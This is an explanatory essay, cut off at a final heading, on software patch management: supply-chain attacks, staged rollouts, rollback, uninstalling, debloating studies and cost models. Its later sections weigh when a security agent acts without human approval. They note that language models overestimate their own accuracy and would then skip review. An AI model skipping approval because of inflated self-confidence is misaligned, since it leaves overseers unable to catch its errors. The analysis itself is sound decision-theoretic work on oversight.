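After the outage, some people claimed that attackers could have exploited the same flaw. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) denies that the flaw would let anyone run their own code or gain extra privileges. Any update system is still an attractive target, because customers have already agreed to install whatever it delivers.

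The standard protection is a cryptographic signature, which shows that a file came from someone with the maker's key and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't help if an attacker alters the file before the maker signs it. In 2020 intruders added a back door to the network-management software of the US company SolarWinds, which then signed the software and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers.

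Attackers can publish malicious updates to open-source packages using one developer's stolen login. On 8 September 2025, they used a fake security email to trick a maintainer on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. They then published malicious versions of 18 packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The added code diverted cryptocurrency payments, and the versions stayed available for about two hours. A week later, a program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages.

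Many developers now wait a few days before installing a new version. In the same month as these attacks, the package installer pnpm added a setting that rejects any version younger than a chosen age. A one-day wait would have avoided the 18 malicious packages. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime, usually a security company that scans new releases, and it fails when the attacker hides the code well. In February 2024 a back door appeared in xz, a compression tool common on Linux, and an engineer discovered it by chance about five weeks later.

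Waiting to install a patch also gives other users time to find ordinary faults, but a few days will reveal only the obvious ones. In Beale's kernel data for 2018 to 2023, each fix had an average of 0.024 follow-up corrections in the first 30 days and 0.076 in two years, so about two thirds of the corrections came after the first month.

A seven-day wait would miss a three-day deadline, and attackers were exploiting the WordPress flaw of July 2026 within three days of the patch. Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes package updates, delays routine updates but not updates that fix a known vulnerability. This compromise seems sensible, because most new versions don't fix a vulnerability and delaying them does little harm.

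The exception to the waiting period has to depend on an independent record, such as a CVE entry that names the fixed version. If a security agent skips the wait whenever the release notes mention an urgent security fix, an attacker can get a malicious release installed immediately by putting those words in the notes. Even with a genuine CVE entry, someone could tamper with the release that contains the fix. That risk is usually worth taking when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, because waiting leaves the machine open to a known attack.

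### Testing on a copy and then in stages

The first safeguard is to install the patch on a test copy, a machine with the same software and settings as the real one but no real users. This catches problems such as a server that won't start or a program that doesn't work with the new version. But a copy rarely has the same workload, hardware and outside connections. A copy of Larkfield's web server probably wouldn't reveal the problem with the courier, because the courier's system doesn't connect to the copy.

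A staged rollout then installs the patch on a few live machines, and on the rest only if those stay healthy. How much this reveals depends on the number of machines and on how common the fault is. If a patch breaks a share *p* of machines, each one has a probability of 1 − *p* of surviving. All *n* test machines survive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

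P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Test machines | Patch breaks 0.1% | Patch breaks 1% | Patch breaks 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a patch breaks a fraction *p* of machines, a test needs about 3/*p* machines to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Larkfield has 400 laptops, so it can't reliably detect a fault that affects one machine in a thousand, even by installing the patch on all of them. It doesn't need to, since such a fault would probably break one laptop or none.

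Installing a patch in stages limits damage most when the patch would break a large share of machines. If a patch that breaks 10 percent of laptops went to all 400 of Larkfield's at once, about 40 would break. If it went first to four laptops and then to another 40, the chance of at least one failure would be 34 percent in the first group and 99 percent by the end of the second. Larkfield could usually stop with four or five broken laptops. The CrowdStrike update crashed nearly every machine that loaded it, so a handful of test machines would have been enough to reveal the fault.

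A patch that passes a small test can still break many machines. If it breaks none of 20 test laptops, it could still break 14 percent of the others, because at that rate a group of 20 would have no failures about one time in twenty.

The formula also assumes that the test machines resemble the rest and fail independently of each other. If Larkfield tests only on its IT department's new laptops, none will have a driver from old disc-burning software, so the tests can't detect the Windows startup fault, however many laptops it uses. A random group of 20 has only a 5 percent chance of including the one laptop that runs payroll. It's better to deliberately include at least one machine of each kind. For the payroll laptop, this means testing on a copy, because a failure on the real one would stop the payroll.

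### Noticing a failure and stopping

A staged rollout limits damage only to the extent that the health checks after each stage catch problems. The simplest checks test whether a machine starts and responds. A laptop can pass these in the afternoon and still fail to run the payroll script that night. A better check tests the work the machine does, for example by running the script on sample data or placing a test order on the website. A missing report should count as a failure, since a crashed machine can't send one.

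Some faults take time to appear. A program that slowly uses up memory may run for a week before it crashes, and a job that runs at the end of the month won't fail before then. A rollout in three stages a day apart already takes up two of the three days that CISA allows for its most urgent class, and the last group of machines stays exposed for those two days.

An automatic halt stops the rollout when too many machines fail, but the threshold is hard to set. If 1 percent of laptops crash on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, a group of 40 has a 33 percent chance of at least one crash even if the patch is harmless. Stopping at the first crash would therefore interrupt a third of harmless rollouts at that stage. Stopping only after three crashes would interrupt fewer than 1 percent of them, but would usually miss a patch that breaks one laptop in 40. Comparing the group with similar laptops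 that haven't received the patch would help distinguish crashes caused by the patch from unrelated ones.

Halting an update also protects only the machines that haven't received it yet. By the time CrowdStrike withdrew its update, every machine that had been online could already have downloaded it.

### Rollback, and changes that can't be undone

Rollback returns a system to its state before the change, often from a snapshot, a copy of the machine's disk at one moment. Rollback also restores the vulnerability. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the owner needs to take the machine offline or filter its traffic before rolling back.

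Restoring a snapshot also erases whatever the machine has saved since. If Larkfield's web server takes 50 orders between the snapshot and the rollback, those orders are lost unless another machine has a copy. Removing only the patch avoids this, but not every patch has an uninstaller, and an uninstaller may leave changed settings behind.

A faulty update can also damage the recovery tools. Microsoft's security update of 14 October 2025 disabled USB keyboards and mice in the Windows recovery screen, where a user would go to undo a failed update. Microsoft fixed the fault six days later. Until then, someone whose desktop computer had only a USB keyboard and mouse could use Windows normally but could not operate the recovery screen.

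Some changes can't be rolled back. A database upgrade may convert its files to a format that the old version can't read. Some devices block older versions of their built-in software so that attackers can't reinstall a vulnerable one. Restoring a snapshot of a machine doesn't recall emails or payments it has sent, or bring back records it has deleted on another system. Before making a change of this kind, an administrator or agent needs a separate backup that someone has tested by restoring it, though a backup can't reverse a sent payment.

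### Patching without a restart, and scanning again

In hot patching on Linux, the running kernel loads a corrected version of a function and redirects calls from the old one to the new one. This suits small fixes, but it is much harder when a fix changes how the kernel arranges data in memory, because the old arrangement is already in use. Such fixes generally have to wait for a restart. A faulty hot patch can crash the machine immediately. If nobody installs the permanent update on the disk, the machine may go back to the vulnerable kernel when it next restarts.

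The final safeguard is to scan the machine again, which catches failed installations like those of November 2026. Most scanners compare version numbers, though, so they can report an incomplete fix as complete. Running the original exploit is a stronger test, but a fix may block that exploit and still allow a variation. Woo and colleagues describe such a case in Electron, a tool for building desktop programs. The first fix used a list to check for dangerous links, and attackers could get past it by changing the capitalization.

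Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, advise users to install all the patches for a vulnerability in chronological order. Following that advice means continuing to look for new patches after marking the flaw as fixed. The patch that completes an incomplete fix arrives about six months after that fix, going by Li and Paxson's median.

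## When is uninstalling the software better than patching it?

Uninstalling is usually better when nobody needs the program or its maker has stopped fixing it. If people need it and a patch exists, patching is usually better. The hard part is finding out whether a person, a script or another program still needs it.

A patch fixes only known flaws, while uninstalling the software also ends exposure to flaws nobody has found yet. Suppose the archiving tool on Larkfield's laptops turns out to have two serious flaws a year, and the company takes 43 days to fix each, the median in Verizon's 2026 report. If the two periods don't overlap, attackers have 86 days a year to exploit a known flaw. Uninstalling the tool removes that exposure, but anyone who switches to another archiving program is exposed to that program's flaws instead.

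Uninstalling also works when there is no patch. Qualys' *Zero-Day Remediation Meets Operational Resiliency* describes a commercial product whose AI agent can choose a remedy and carry it out. The product offers uninstalling as a remedy for software that is unsupported, unauthorised or unused. Unauthorised software, such as a remote-access program that an employee installed without asking, is a good candidate because the IT department doesn't know to update it. But an intruder, rather than an employee, may have installed such a program, so staff should save the evidence before removing it.

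### What an uninstaller removes and what it leaves

An uninstaller works from a record made during installation. On Windows, the installer usually registers a command that undoes the installation. On Linux, a package manager keeps a list of each package's files. The uninstaller stops the program and its background services, deletes the listed files and removes the menu entries. Files in use may stay until the next restart.

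Anything outside that record tends to stay. Many uninstallers keep documents, settings and licence keys in case the user reinstalls the program. A firewall rule that an administrator added by hand also stays and continues to let traffic in. The disc-burning driver that stopped some Windows 11 computers from starting in 2026 was also left over from old software.

Uninstalling a program can break other programs if it deletes a shared library, which is a file of code that several programs use. If the uninstaller leaves the library and the flaw is in it, the machine is still vulnerable. Some programs also include their own copy of a library. Uninstalling Larkfield's archiving tool would not remove the same decompression code from an email program, and a scanner that only reads the list of installed programs would report the laptop as fixed.

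The removal of Adobe Flash Player, a browser add-on for video and games, had several of these problems. According to Microsoft's *KB4577586* (2020), the update that removed Flash from Windows deleted only the copy that Windows had installed. A copy installed from elsewhere stayed, but the update could delete its settings, in which case the user had to reinstall it. Windows Latest's *Windows 10 KB4577586 update is rolling out to remove Flash Player* (2021) adds that Flash components could also remain through other companies' programs.

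Software projects also accumulate references to libraries they no longer use. *PyTrim* (2025) gives the example of softlayer-python, whose developers replaced the prettytable library with another in May 2022. They removed every use of prettytable from the source code but left its name in four configuration files. Such an entry can make an installer download the unneeded library again, along with any flaws in it.

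Reinstalling a program doesn't necessarily restore what was there before. The installer starts from default settings and often supplies only the newest version, which may not accept an old script's commands. The licence may allow a limited number of activations, or the maker may have taken the download offline. To undo the Flash update, Microsoft offered owners the choice of returning to a restore point from before the update, if they had switched that feature on, or doing a fresh installation of Windows. Before uninstalling anything, an agent should therefore save the installer for the exact version, the settings and the licence key, or take a snapshot of the whole machine.

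### Finding out what still needs the program

A package manager records some dependencies, namely the packages each program declares that it needs, and these lists are long. In *PacJam* (2022), Pashakhanloo, Machiry and colleagues found that version 57 of the Chromium browser required 298 other packages on Linux, 39 directly and the rest indirectly. If an administrator tries to remove one of these, the package manager warns that Chromium depends on it.

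A home-made script usually has no list of the programs it needs, so its dependence on a program is hidden until that program is removed. HotHardware's *Microsoft Pushes Windows 10 KB4577586 Update To Kill Adobe Flash For Good* mentions that a railway in China came to a halt after Flash stopped working there. The article gives no details, so it is weak evidence of how serious the disruption was, but few people would expect a railway to depend on a browser add-on known for games.

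Larkfield's usage records omit the payroll script because they cover only signed-in people, and the script runs under an account that no person uses. An agent relying on those records would have good reason to uninstall the archiving tool from every laptop where nobody had opened it.

With administrator rights, the agent could search each laptop's scheduled tasks and script files for the archiving tool's name. If the laptops log every program that starts, it could also see what started the tool and when. Either search would probably find the payroll script within minutes.

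Both searches can miss uses of the tool. The scheduled task might run a script from a shared network drive that the agent doesn't search. Another program might load the tool's library without ever starting the tool. A job that runs once a year has only about a 25 percent chance of appearing in a 90-day log. The agent also wouldn't learn why the script uses this particular tool. The bank might accept payroll files only in the tool's encrypted format, and would then reject files made with a different archiving program.

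A trial period covers some of these gaps. Larkfield could block the tool from starting but leave its files and settings in place. Many blocking systems have a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, and it is safer to start with that. On the first night, the log would show that the payroll account had started the tool, and the payroll would still run. Larkfield could exempt that laptop and then turn on blocking for the others. If something else failed, an administrator could lift the block in a minute.

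Logging alone gives no protection, so it suits a flaw that can wait. If attackers were already sending out malicious archives, Larkfield would have to block the tool immediately. The payroll run would then fail on the first night unless someone had already found the script, but staff could find the cause in the log and run the script again in the morning. This assumes the script stops when the tool doesn't start. A badly written script might carry on and delete the original files without having archived them.

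The trial also has to be long enough to catch infrequent jobs. A 30-day trial has about an 8 percent chance of including a job that runs once a year. Asking the finance department about year-end jobs and keeping the saved installer for at least a year are more practical than extending every trial to a year.

### What happened when researchers removed software

Researchers call the removal of unneeded software or code "debloating". Most of their experiments remove parts of a program or its supporting files rather than uninstalling the whole program, but both require deciding what is unneeded.

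The closest experiment to uninstalling is Pashakhanloo and colleagues' work on ten Linux programs, including Firefox and the VLC media player. They worked out which packages each program's code could reach, then recorded which ones it used in between 100 and 740 typical tasks. Removing the rest cut the number of packages by 66 percent and the number of known CVEs by 46 percent on average. Eight people then used the reduced Firefox as they would any browser, and nothing failed. That result is encouraging, but the test was small, and everyday use is more likely to reveal a broken browser feature than a broken payroll script that people have forgotten about.

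Other experiments found reductions in the same range or larger:

- Jahanshahi, Azad and colleagues, in *Minimalist*, removed 18 percent of the code of four web applications and 38 percent of their known vulnerabilities.
- *AnimateDead*, also on web applications, reports a 47 percent cut in code and the removal of 35 to 65 percent of past CVEs.
- *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) covers containers, which are bundles of a program with the files it needs to run. Removing unused files eliminated between 66 and 99 percent of the CVEs in each.

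These percentages count flaws, and attacks may fall by less because unused code is often harder for an attacker to reach. Attackers can still reach it sometimes. For example, VLC had a flaw in a component that it loads only for one type of video file, so an attacker could send such a file to someone who had never played one. Similarly, on the 370 laptops where nobody uses the archiving tool, someone could open it for the first time by double-clicking a malicious attachment.

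Removal sometimes broke most of the applications tested. Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2023), in *The Cure is in the Cause*, tried two removal tools on the 20 most downloaded application containers on Docker Hub, a public library of containers. Both tools monitored a container while it performed a set of tasks, then deleted the files it hadn't opened. Only seven containers still worked after one tool and eight after the other, even though they were tested on the same tasks. One reason was that the tools began monitoring after the container had started, so they deleted files it needed only at startup. Hassan, Tahir and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Container Debloaters*, had better results with SlimToolkit, one of the same two tools, which shrank the containers by about 79 percent and broke two of seven.

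Removing code from inside a program is harder still. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues cut down 11 programs by hand for *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (2026), keeping one function of each and the error handling it needed, then compared the results with those of automatic tools. Four tools that relied on watching test runs deleted, on average, 29 to 73 percent of the lines that should have stayed, and 94 percent in the worst single result. Three tools that analysed the code without running it deleted almost nothing important but kept 66 to 85 percent of the functions that should have gone. *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025) found a similar trade-off in ProGuard, a more aggressive tool that removed unneeded code more thoroughly but was less reliable at keeping what programs needed.

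Much of the wrongly deleted code handled errors, which test runs rarely trigger. After three of the tools removed such code from uniq, a program that filters out repeated lines, invalid input sent it into an endless loop. While reducing rm, the Linux command that deletes files, a tool called Blade removed a safeguard that makes rm skip the entries for the current and parent folders. When Blade then tested whether rm still worked, the test deleted the container's folder of essential programs and crashed the whole process. An agent that tries out removals on a live system could do similar damage, and that system, unlike the container, may not be disposable.

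Pashakhanloo and colleagues also measured the effects of disabling a vulnerable package in an emergency. They replaced each package that had a serious CVE with a stand-in that stops the program if it tries to use the missing part. For 78 percent of Firefox's serious CVEs, disabling the package affected none of the tested tasks. For a flaw in libpng, a common image library, doing so could stop every task. An agent couldn't tell these cases apart by their CVSS scores, so it has to find out what the package does before disabling it.

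None of these experiments involved uninstalling whole applications from office computers, so they don't give a failure rate for a decision like Larkfield's. Qualys says customers rolled back fewer than 0.1 percent of the 150 million patches its systems installed in a year, but it gives no such figure for uninstalls.

### Products that their makers no longer support

When a maker stops issuing patches, the owner can only remove the product, replace it or try to shield it. Removal was an easy choice for Flash. Adobe ended support on 31 December 2020, two months after Microsoft published an optional update that removed Flash. According to HotHardware, users later reported that the update was installing itself automatically. By then Flash Player no longer worked, so removing it took away very little.

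Unsupported network hardware is harder to remove because it still serves a purpose. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and Britain's NCSC, warns that state-backed attackers use such devices to get into networks. Edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and gateways for remote workers, sit at the boundary of a network and can be reached from outside it. They are unsupported once their manufacturers stop monitoring them for defects and issuing patches.

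In February 2026 CISA made removal compulsory for civilian federal agencies through a directive called BOD 26-02. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* lists the deadlines, counted from publication:

- Immediately, agencies must update unsupported software on these devices to a supported version if one exists.
- Within three months, they must report which devices on CISA's list they own.
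- Within 12 months, they must retire the listed devices whose support has ended.
- Within 18 months, they must retire all the other unsupported edge devices they have identified.
- Within 24 months, they must have a continuing process that finds devices before their support ends and retires them in time.

CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told CyberScoop that unsupported devices "should never remain on enterprise networks". Agencies still have a year to remove them. An agency that unplugs its firewall before the new one arrives loses either its connection or its protection. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, an agency also doesn't have to install an update otherwise required immediately if it would break a mission-critical function. The first removal deadline falls in February 2027, so it is too early to tell how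 many agencies will meet it.

CISA acts faster when attackers have already broken in. In *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive on two flaws in Cisco firewalls, CISA ordered agencies to collect evidence of a break-in, disconnect the unsupported devices and upgrade the ones they were keeping. Losing a firewall temporarily does less harm than leaving an intruder in control of it.

These precedents don't apply to Larkfield's payroll database because its supplier still supports it. Larkfield can't pay anyone without the database and would need months to replace it, so the company has to protect it in place until a replacement is ready.

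### Disabling, isolating and restricting

Several measures can block attacks on a flaw without patching or uninstalling the program, but they work only if they match the route an attack would take. Cutting the archiving tool off from the network would achieve little, because a malicious archive arrives by email and the tool opens it on the laptop. If the flaw affects only one old archive format, disabling that format would help a great deal. A firewall rule suits the payroll database better, because attacks on it would come over the network. However, the rule has to admit the payroll application, so an attacker who takes over that application can still reach the database.

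Larkfield could also restrict the archiving tool to the 30 people who use it and the payroll account. This protects everyone else, but those 30 are the people most likely to open an archive, so their copies still need the patch. After the trial, it is probably best to uninstall the tool from the laptops that don't need it and patch it on the rest.

Temporary measures often become permanent. Red Hat warns that once a machine is in quarantine, patching it seems less urgent and gets postponed. When the patch arrives weeks later, nobody remembers which systems had which workaround. Red Hat recommends one automated procedure that isolates the machine, installs the patch when it comes out, checks that the machine works and then lifts the isolation. The company sells Ansible, an automation product, but its advice is also sound for an administrator who follows the steps by hand. Red Hat also accepts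 that some critical systems can't tolerate quarantine, and Qualys treats isolating a machine as a last resort.

The four main options compare as follows:

| | Protection given | Function lost | Ease of reversal | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Removes the known flaw if the fix is complete, but not later flaws | Usually none | Often possible, but brings the flaw back | The patch breaks something else or fixes only part of the flaw |
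| Uninstall | Removes known and future flaws in that copy of the program | Everything the program did | Uncertain, because settings, licences or the old version may be gone | A script or another program needed it, or a bundled copy remains |
| Disable | Blocks attacks on the disabled program or feature for as long as it stays off | The disabled program or feature | Usually easy, because the files and settings are still there | A hidden user stops working, or someone switches it back on before patching |
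| Isolate | Blocks attacks that need the closed connections | Anything that needs those connections | Easy if someone recorded the old network rules | The attack comes by a route that is still open, or the patch never follows |

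## How should the risk of acting be weighed against the risk of waiting?

An administrator who installs a patch on its first day may be the one who discovers that it breaks something. One who waits for others to find out may suffer a break-in first. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this choice into arithmetic with two curves. The risk from the patch falls over time, because other users install it and report its faults. The risk of a break-in rises, because more attackers learn about the flaw and share tools that exploit it. The administrator should patch as soon as:

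p_fail × cost of recovering from a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ p_breach × cost of recovering from a break-in

Here p_fail is the chance that a patch with no reported faults is faulty, and p_breach is the chance of a break-in if the machine stays unpatched. Both depend on the number of days since the patch came out. If installing costs almost nothing, and a break-in costs C times as much to clean up as a bad patch, the condition for patching becomes p_fail ≤ C × p_breach. The right time to patch therefore comes earlier when a break-in would cost more.

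The authors based the falling curve on 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 112 had patches, and the makers later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, about 18 percent. Half of the 20 faults surfaced within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500. The curve bends at about 10 days and again at about 30, so the authors recommend patching at one of those two points. This is thin evidence for a general rule, and they acknowledge that the bends could be due to chance because the sample has so few patches.

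They had no measurements of how the risk of a break-in rises over time. Many victims never report break-ins, and the risk varies from site to site, so administrators have to estimate it for their own site. The 10- and 30-day figures are therefore based only on faults in patches and would be the same for a harmless flaw as for a dangerous one.

Waiting also depends on others installing updates early, and the researchers who recommend it admit in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (Jenkins, Wolters and Vaniea, 2023) shows how much work early installers do. It traces two Windows updates from August 2017 through 42 web pages with 489 posts and comments. The updates had no known problems at release. Administrators then found faults and shared workarounds, and Microsoft issued a correction, followed by a second one because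 the first had introduced security problems. Jenkins and colleagues deliberately chose an unusually troublesome case, but a company that installed these updates a month late would have benefited from all of that work without doing any of it.

### What faster exploitation has changed

Beattie and colleagues measured time from the patch's release and assumed that the risk of a break-in started low and grew. That assumption was more reasonable when attackers were slower. The average time to exploit was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates it at minus seven days for 2025. Even if a few extreme cases account for much of that fall, the risk is high on the first day for any flaw that attackers are already using, and a ten-day wait could leave the system unpatched when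 the risk is highest.

AI could make the risk of waiting rise even faster if attackers gain more from it than defenders. In an illustrative calculation from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), speeding up both attackers and defenders fourfold quadruples the rate of successful exploits, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Speeding up only the attackers raises it to 13.23.

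Evidence from past attacks also suggests that waiting a month to install a patch can lose much of its protection. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) uses reports of more than 350 campaigns by 86 skilled attack groups between 2008 and 2020 to calculate the chance that a targeted company would have been open to attack through five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Acrobat Reader. The chance was 22 percent for a company that installed every update immediately, 58 percent for one that waited a month, and 72 percent for one that waited three months. Because the reports rarely gave exact days, these figures assume that when an update and an attack fell in the same month, the update came first. If the attack came first, the difference is much smaller, with a 58 percent chance for immediate updates and 64 percent for a month's wait.

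The same study compared installing every update a month late with installing updates only after someone had published a CVE, also a month late. The second policy required 44 updates instead of 357, and the chance of compromise was nearly the same. The British policy of updating by default therefore seems worth the extra work only if the updates are installed quickly.

Cost also affects how soon organisations patch. *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies* (2012) finds that military organisations, which worry less about cost, tend to patch their networks as soon as a patch arrives, but that neither they nor financial firms do this for unscheduled patches to individual users' computers, because the cost is too high. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* compares policies based on elapsed time with ones based on severity and concludes that there may be no single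 policy that suits every system.

Many developers now delay updates to avoid malicious releases rather than faulty ones. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined popular projects that had set GitHub's update service to delay new versions. Of those that set a general delay, 64 percent chose seven days. They may have copied a common default, since warnings from a security checking tool prompted many of them to switch the feature on.

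### Patching now or in a week

For a single decision, an administrator doesn't need to know either curve in full. It is enough to compare patching today with patching after a wait of *d* days, using these quantities:

- λ is the chance per day that attackers exploit the flaw on this machine.
- *L* is the loss from a break-in.
- *p* is the chance that the patch breaks something if it goes in today, and *p′* is the lower chance after the wait.
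- *B* is the cost of such a breakage.

Patching today has an expected cost of *pB*. Waiting has an expected cost of λ*dL* for the extra exposure, plus *p′B* for the breakage that may still happen. The cost of installing the patch is the same either way, so it drops out. Patching today is cheaper when:

λdL > (p − p′)B

The left side is the harm expected from waiting, and the right side is the harm that waiting is expected to prevent. Multiplying λ by *d* overstates the chance of a break-in, but the difference is negligible when the product is small. At 1 percent a day for seven days, the exact figure is 6.8 percent instead of 7.

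Suppose that Larkfield can patch its web server and that the supplier of its payroll database has finally approved a fixed version. The figures below are illustrative and differ only in the daily chance of exploitation.

| | Web server | Payroll database |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of exploitation (λ) | 1% | 0.01% |
| Loss from a break-in (L) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Wait (d) | 7 days | 7 days |
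| Chance of breakage now, and after the wait (p, p′) | 2%, 0.5% | 2%, 0.5% |
| Cost of a breakage (B) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of waiting | $35,000 | $350 |
| Saving from waiting | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Patch now | Wait |

The database also shows why the best time to patch isn't always the point where Beattie and colleagues' curves cross. Suppose the chance of breakage falls to 0.5 percent in the first week and then stays there. The expected cost of breakage is then $1,000, and exposure adds $50 a day, so the two are equal on day 20. Patching on day 20 has a total expected cost of $2,000, compared with $1,350 on day seven, because the extra 13 days add exposure without making the patch any safer. Larkfield should wait only as long as another day reduces the expected cost of breakage by more than the $50 it adds in exposure.

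That depends on someone learning something during the wait. If Larkfield waits to patch the database, it can learn from other customers' experience. Other companies' experience of uninstalling the archiving tool can't help it predict the effect on its own payroll script, though, so *p′* equals *p* unless someone at Larkfield investigates. The British Ministry of Justice's *Patch Management Guide* reflects this difference. Staff shouldn't normally delay a patch for fear that it may be faulty, and they have three to seven days to install an urgent one on a server. But before removing a system, they must do a new assessment of how this would affect the business and consult the person responsible for that work.

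A third choice is to mitigate the flaw during the wait. If a traffic filter blocked 90 percent of attacks on the web server, λ would fall to 0.1 percent and a week's wait would cost $3,500, close to the $3,000 that waiting saves. Another mitigation is to disable the service temporarily, since many services that an organisation needs all year can stop for a day. Beattie and colleagues left disabling services out of their model, reasoning that a site probably shouldn't be running a service it can do without.

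The answer can also change overnight. If the database flaw enters the KEV catalog and λ jumps to 1 percent, waiting another week costs $35,000. After a decision to wait, a person or program should therefore check every day whether the reasons for waiting still hold.

### Acting now or asking a person

A security agent must also choose between carrying out an action and asking a person to approve it. Suppose the agent's intended action has a chance *r* of being wrong, and a wrong action does harm *H*. A reviewer catches a share *q* of wrong actions. Approval takes *D* days, during which the machine stays vulnerable, and the reviewer's time costs *c*.

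Acting without approval has an expected cost of *rH*. With approval, the reviewer misses some errors, so the expected cost is *r*(1 − *q*)*H* + λ*DL* + *c*. Asking is cheaper when:

rqH > λDL + c

For one of Larkfield's laptops, λ is 0.1 percent and *L* is $30,000. The agent proposes to uninstall the archiving tool and has a 3 percent chance of being wrong. The reviewer takes two days, catches half of all errors and costs $20. The delay costs $60, so asking for approval costs $80 in total.

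If a wrong removal would stop an important job and cost $20,000, approval prevents $300 of expected harm, so the agent should ask. If the agent first takes a snapshot from which someone can restore the laptop, it is no more likely to be right, but the harm from a wrong removal falls to perhaps $1,000. Approval then prevents only $15 of expected harm, so the agent should act without it. The break-even point is a harm of about $5,300.

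*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version of the rule, which assumes that the reviewer is always right and answers immediately. Under this version, an agent should act without asking only if its chance of being correct is at least 1 − *c*/*H*. For the laptop with a snapshot, that threshold is 98 percent, so the agent, which is correct 97 percent of the time, would have to ask. Under the fuller rule it shouldn't ask, because the reviewer misses half the errors and waiting for an answer leaves the laptop vulnerable for two days.

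On the web server, delay is the main cost of seeking approval. Two days of exposure cost $10,000, so with the same agent and reviewer, approval is worthwhile only if a wrong action would cost more than about $668,000. If someone on call answers within an hour, exposure costs about $208 and that threshold falls to about $15,000. Larkfield could therefore have a person approve far more of the agent's actions on that server if reviewers answered faster.

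Speed is also much of the reason for using an agent. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the race between patching and exploitation and finds that deploying patches, rather than writing them, causes most of the delay. If an agent prepares a fix in a minute but then waits two days for approval, most of that delay remains.

Each approval request can also delay the others. If the agent asks separately about each of 400 laptops and every request takes five minutes, the reviewer needs about 33 hours. *Queue & AI* (2026) accounts for this congestion, so when the reviewer is busy, the risk of error has to be higher to justify a review. The delay *D* also grows with the queue. According to *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a system whose defenders are barely keeping up can be very sensitive to small changes in the speed of discovery, patching or attack. A two-day delay that seems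 to add little risk for one laptop could therefore add much more as a general policy.

### Reviewers who reject correct actions

The rule so far assumes that a reviewer never turns down a good action. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects a share *f* of correct actions and each such rejection costs *G*. Asking is then cheaper when:

rqH > λDL + c + (1 − r)fG

If a wrongly rejected action leaves the laptop vulnerable for another 30 days, *G* is $900. A reviewer who rejects 5 percent of correct actions adds about $44 to the cost of asking for approval, bringing it to $124, compared with a benefit of $300. If the reviewer rejects 25 percent of correct actions, the cost rises to $298 and asking is barely worthwhile.

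A reviewer who takes over the whole task needs to be more reliable than one who only checks it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a junior AI agent that can hand its work to a senior one. At the final step, the junior should do so only if its own chance of success is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is now the senior's chance of success, γ is the cost of the handover and *L* is the loss from an error. Handing over to a less reliable senior is therefore never worthwhile. A person who approves actions can be less reliable than the agent and still be useful if they catch some of its mistakes and reject few of its correct actions.

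### When nobody knows the probabilities

Every figure in these examples is invented, and a real administrator would have to guess many of them. The rule can still be useful if it gives the same answer across the plausible range of values. For Larkfield's two systems, the break-even value of λ is about 0.086 percent a day. The web server's λ is more than ten times that value and the database's is less than an eighth of it, so a rough estimate is enough for both. A λ of 0.1 percent is too close to the break-even value for a rough estimate to settle the choice, but the wrong choice would do little harm, provided the other figures are about right.

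An EPSS score, converted from a 30-day probability to a daily one, gives a starting point for λ. For example, a score of 26 percent corresponds to a constant daily chance of 1 percent. The chance for most individual machines should be lower, because the score covers attacks anywhere.

The agent's chance of error is harder to estimate, especially for the agent itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel guest would cancel. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and situation. Their average accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent, while their implied estimates of it ranged from 76 to 97 percent. All eight are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and none of the tasks involved security, so the figures may not apply to security agents.

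Even moderate overconfidence would change the answer for the laptop. If the agent put its chance of being wrong at 0.5 percent instead of 3 percent, it would value approval at $50 instead of $300 and go ahead without asking. With $20,000 at stake, approval is also worthwhile only if the reviewer's catch rate, *q*, is above about 13 percent, so Larkfield would need to measure that rate rather than assume that a person will notice mistakes.

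The arithmetic is easy to teach. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to work out the expected cost before deciding. It made almost no mistakes when they told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it made up an accuracy figure, and only about 84 percent of its decisions were right. It therefore seems safer for Larkfield to calculate *r* from the agent's record on actions of the same kind than to ask the agent how confident it is.

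### One mistake on 400 laptops

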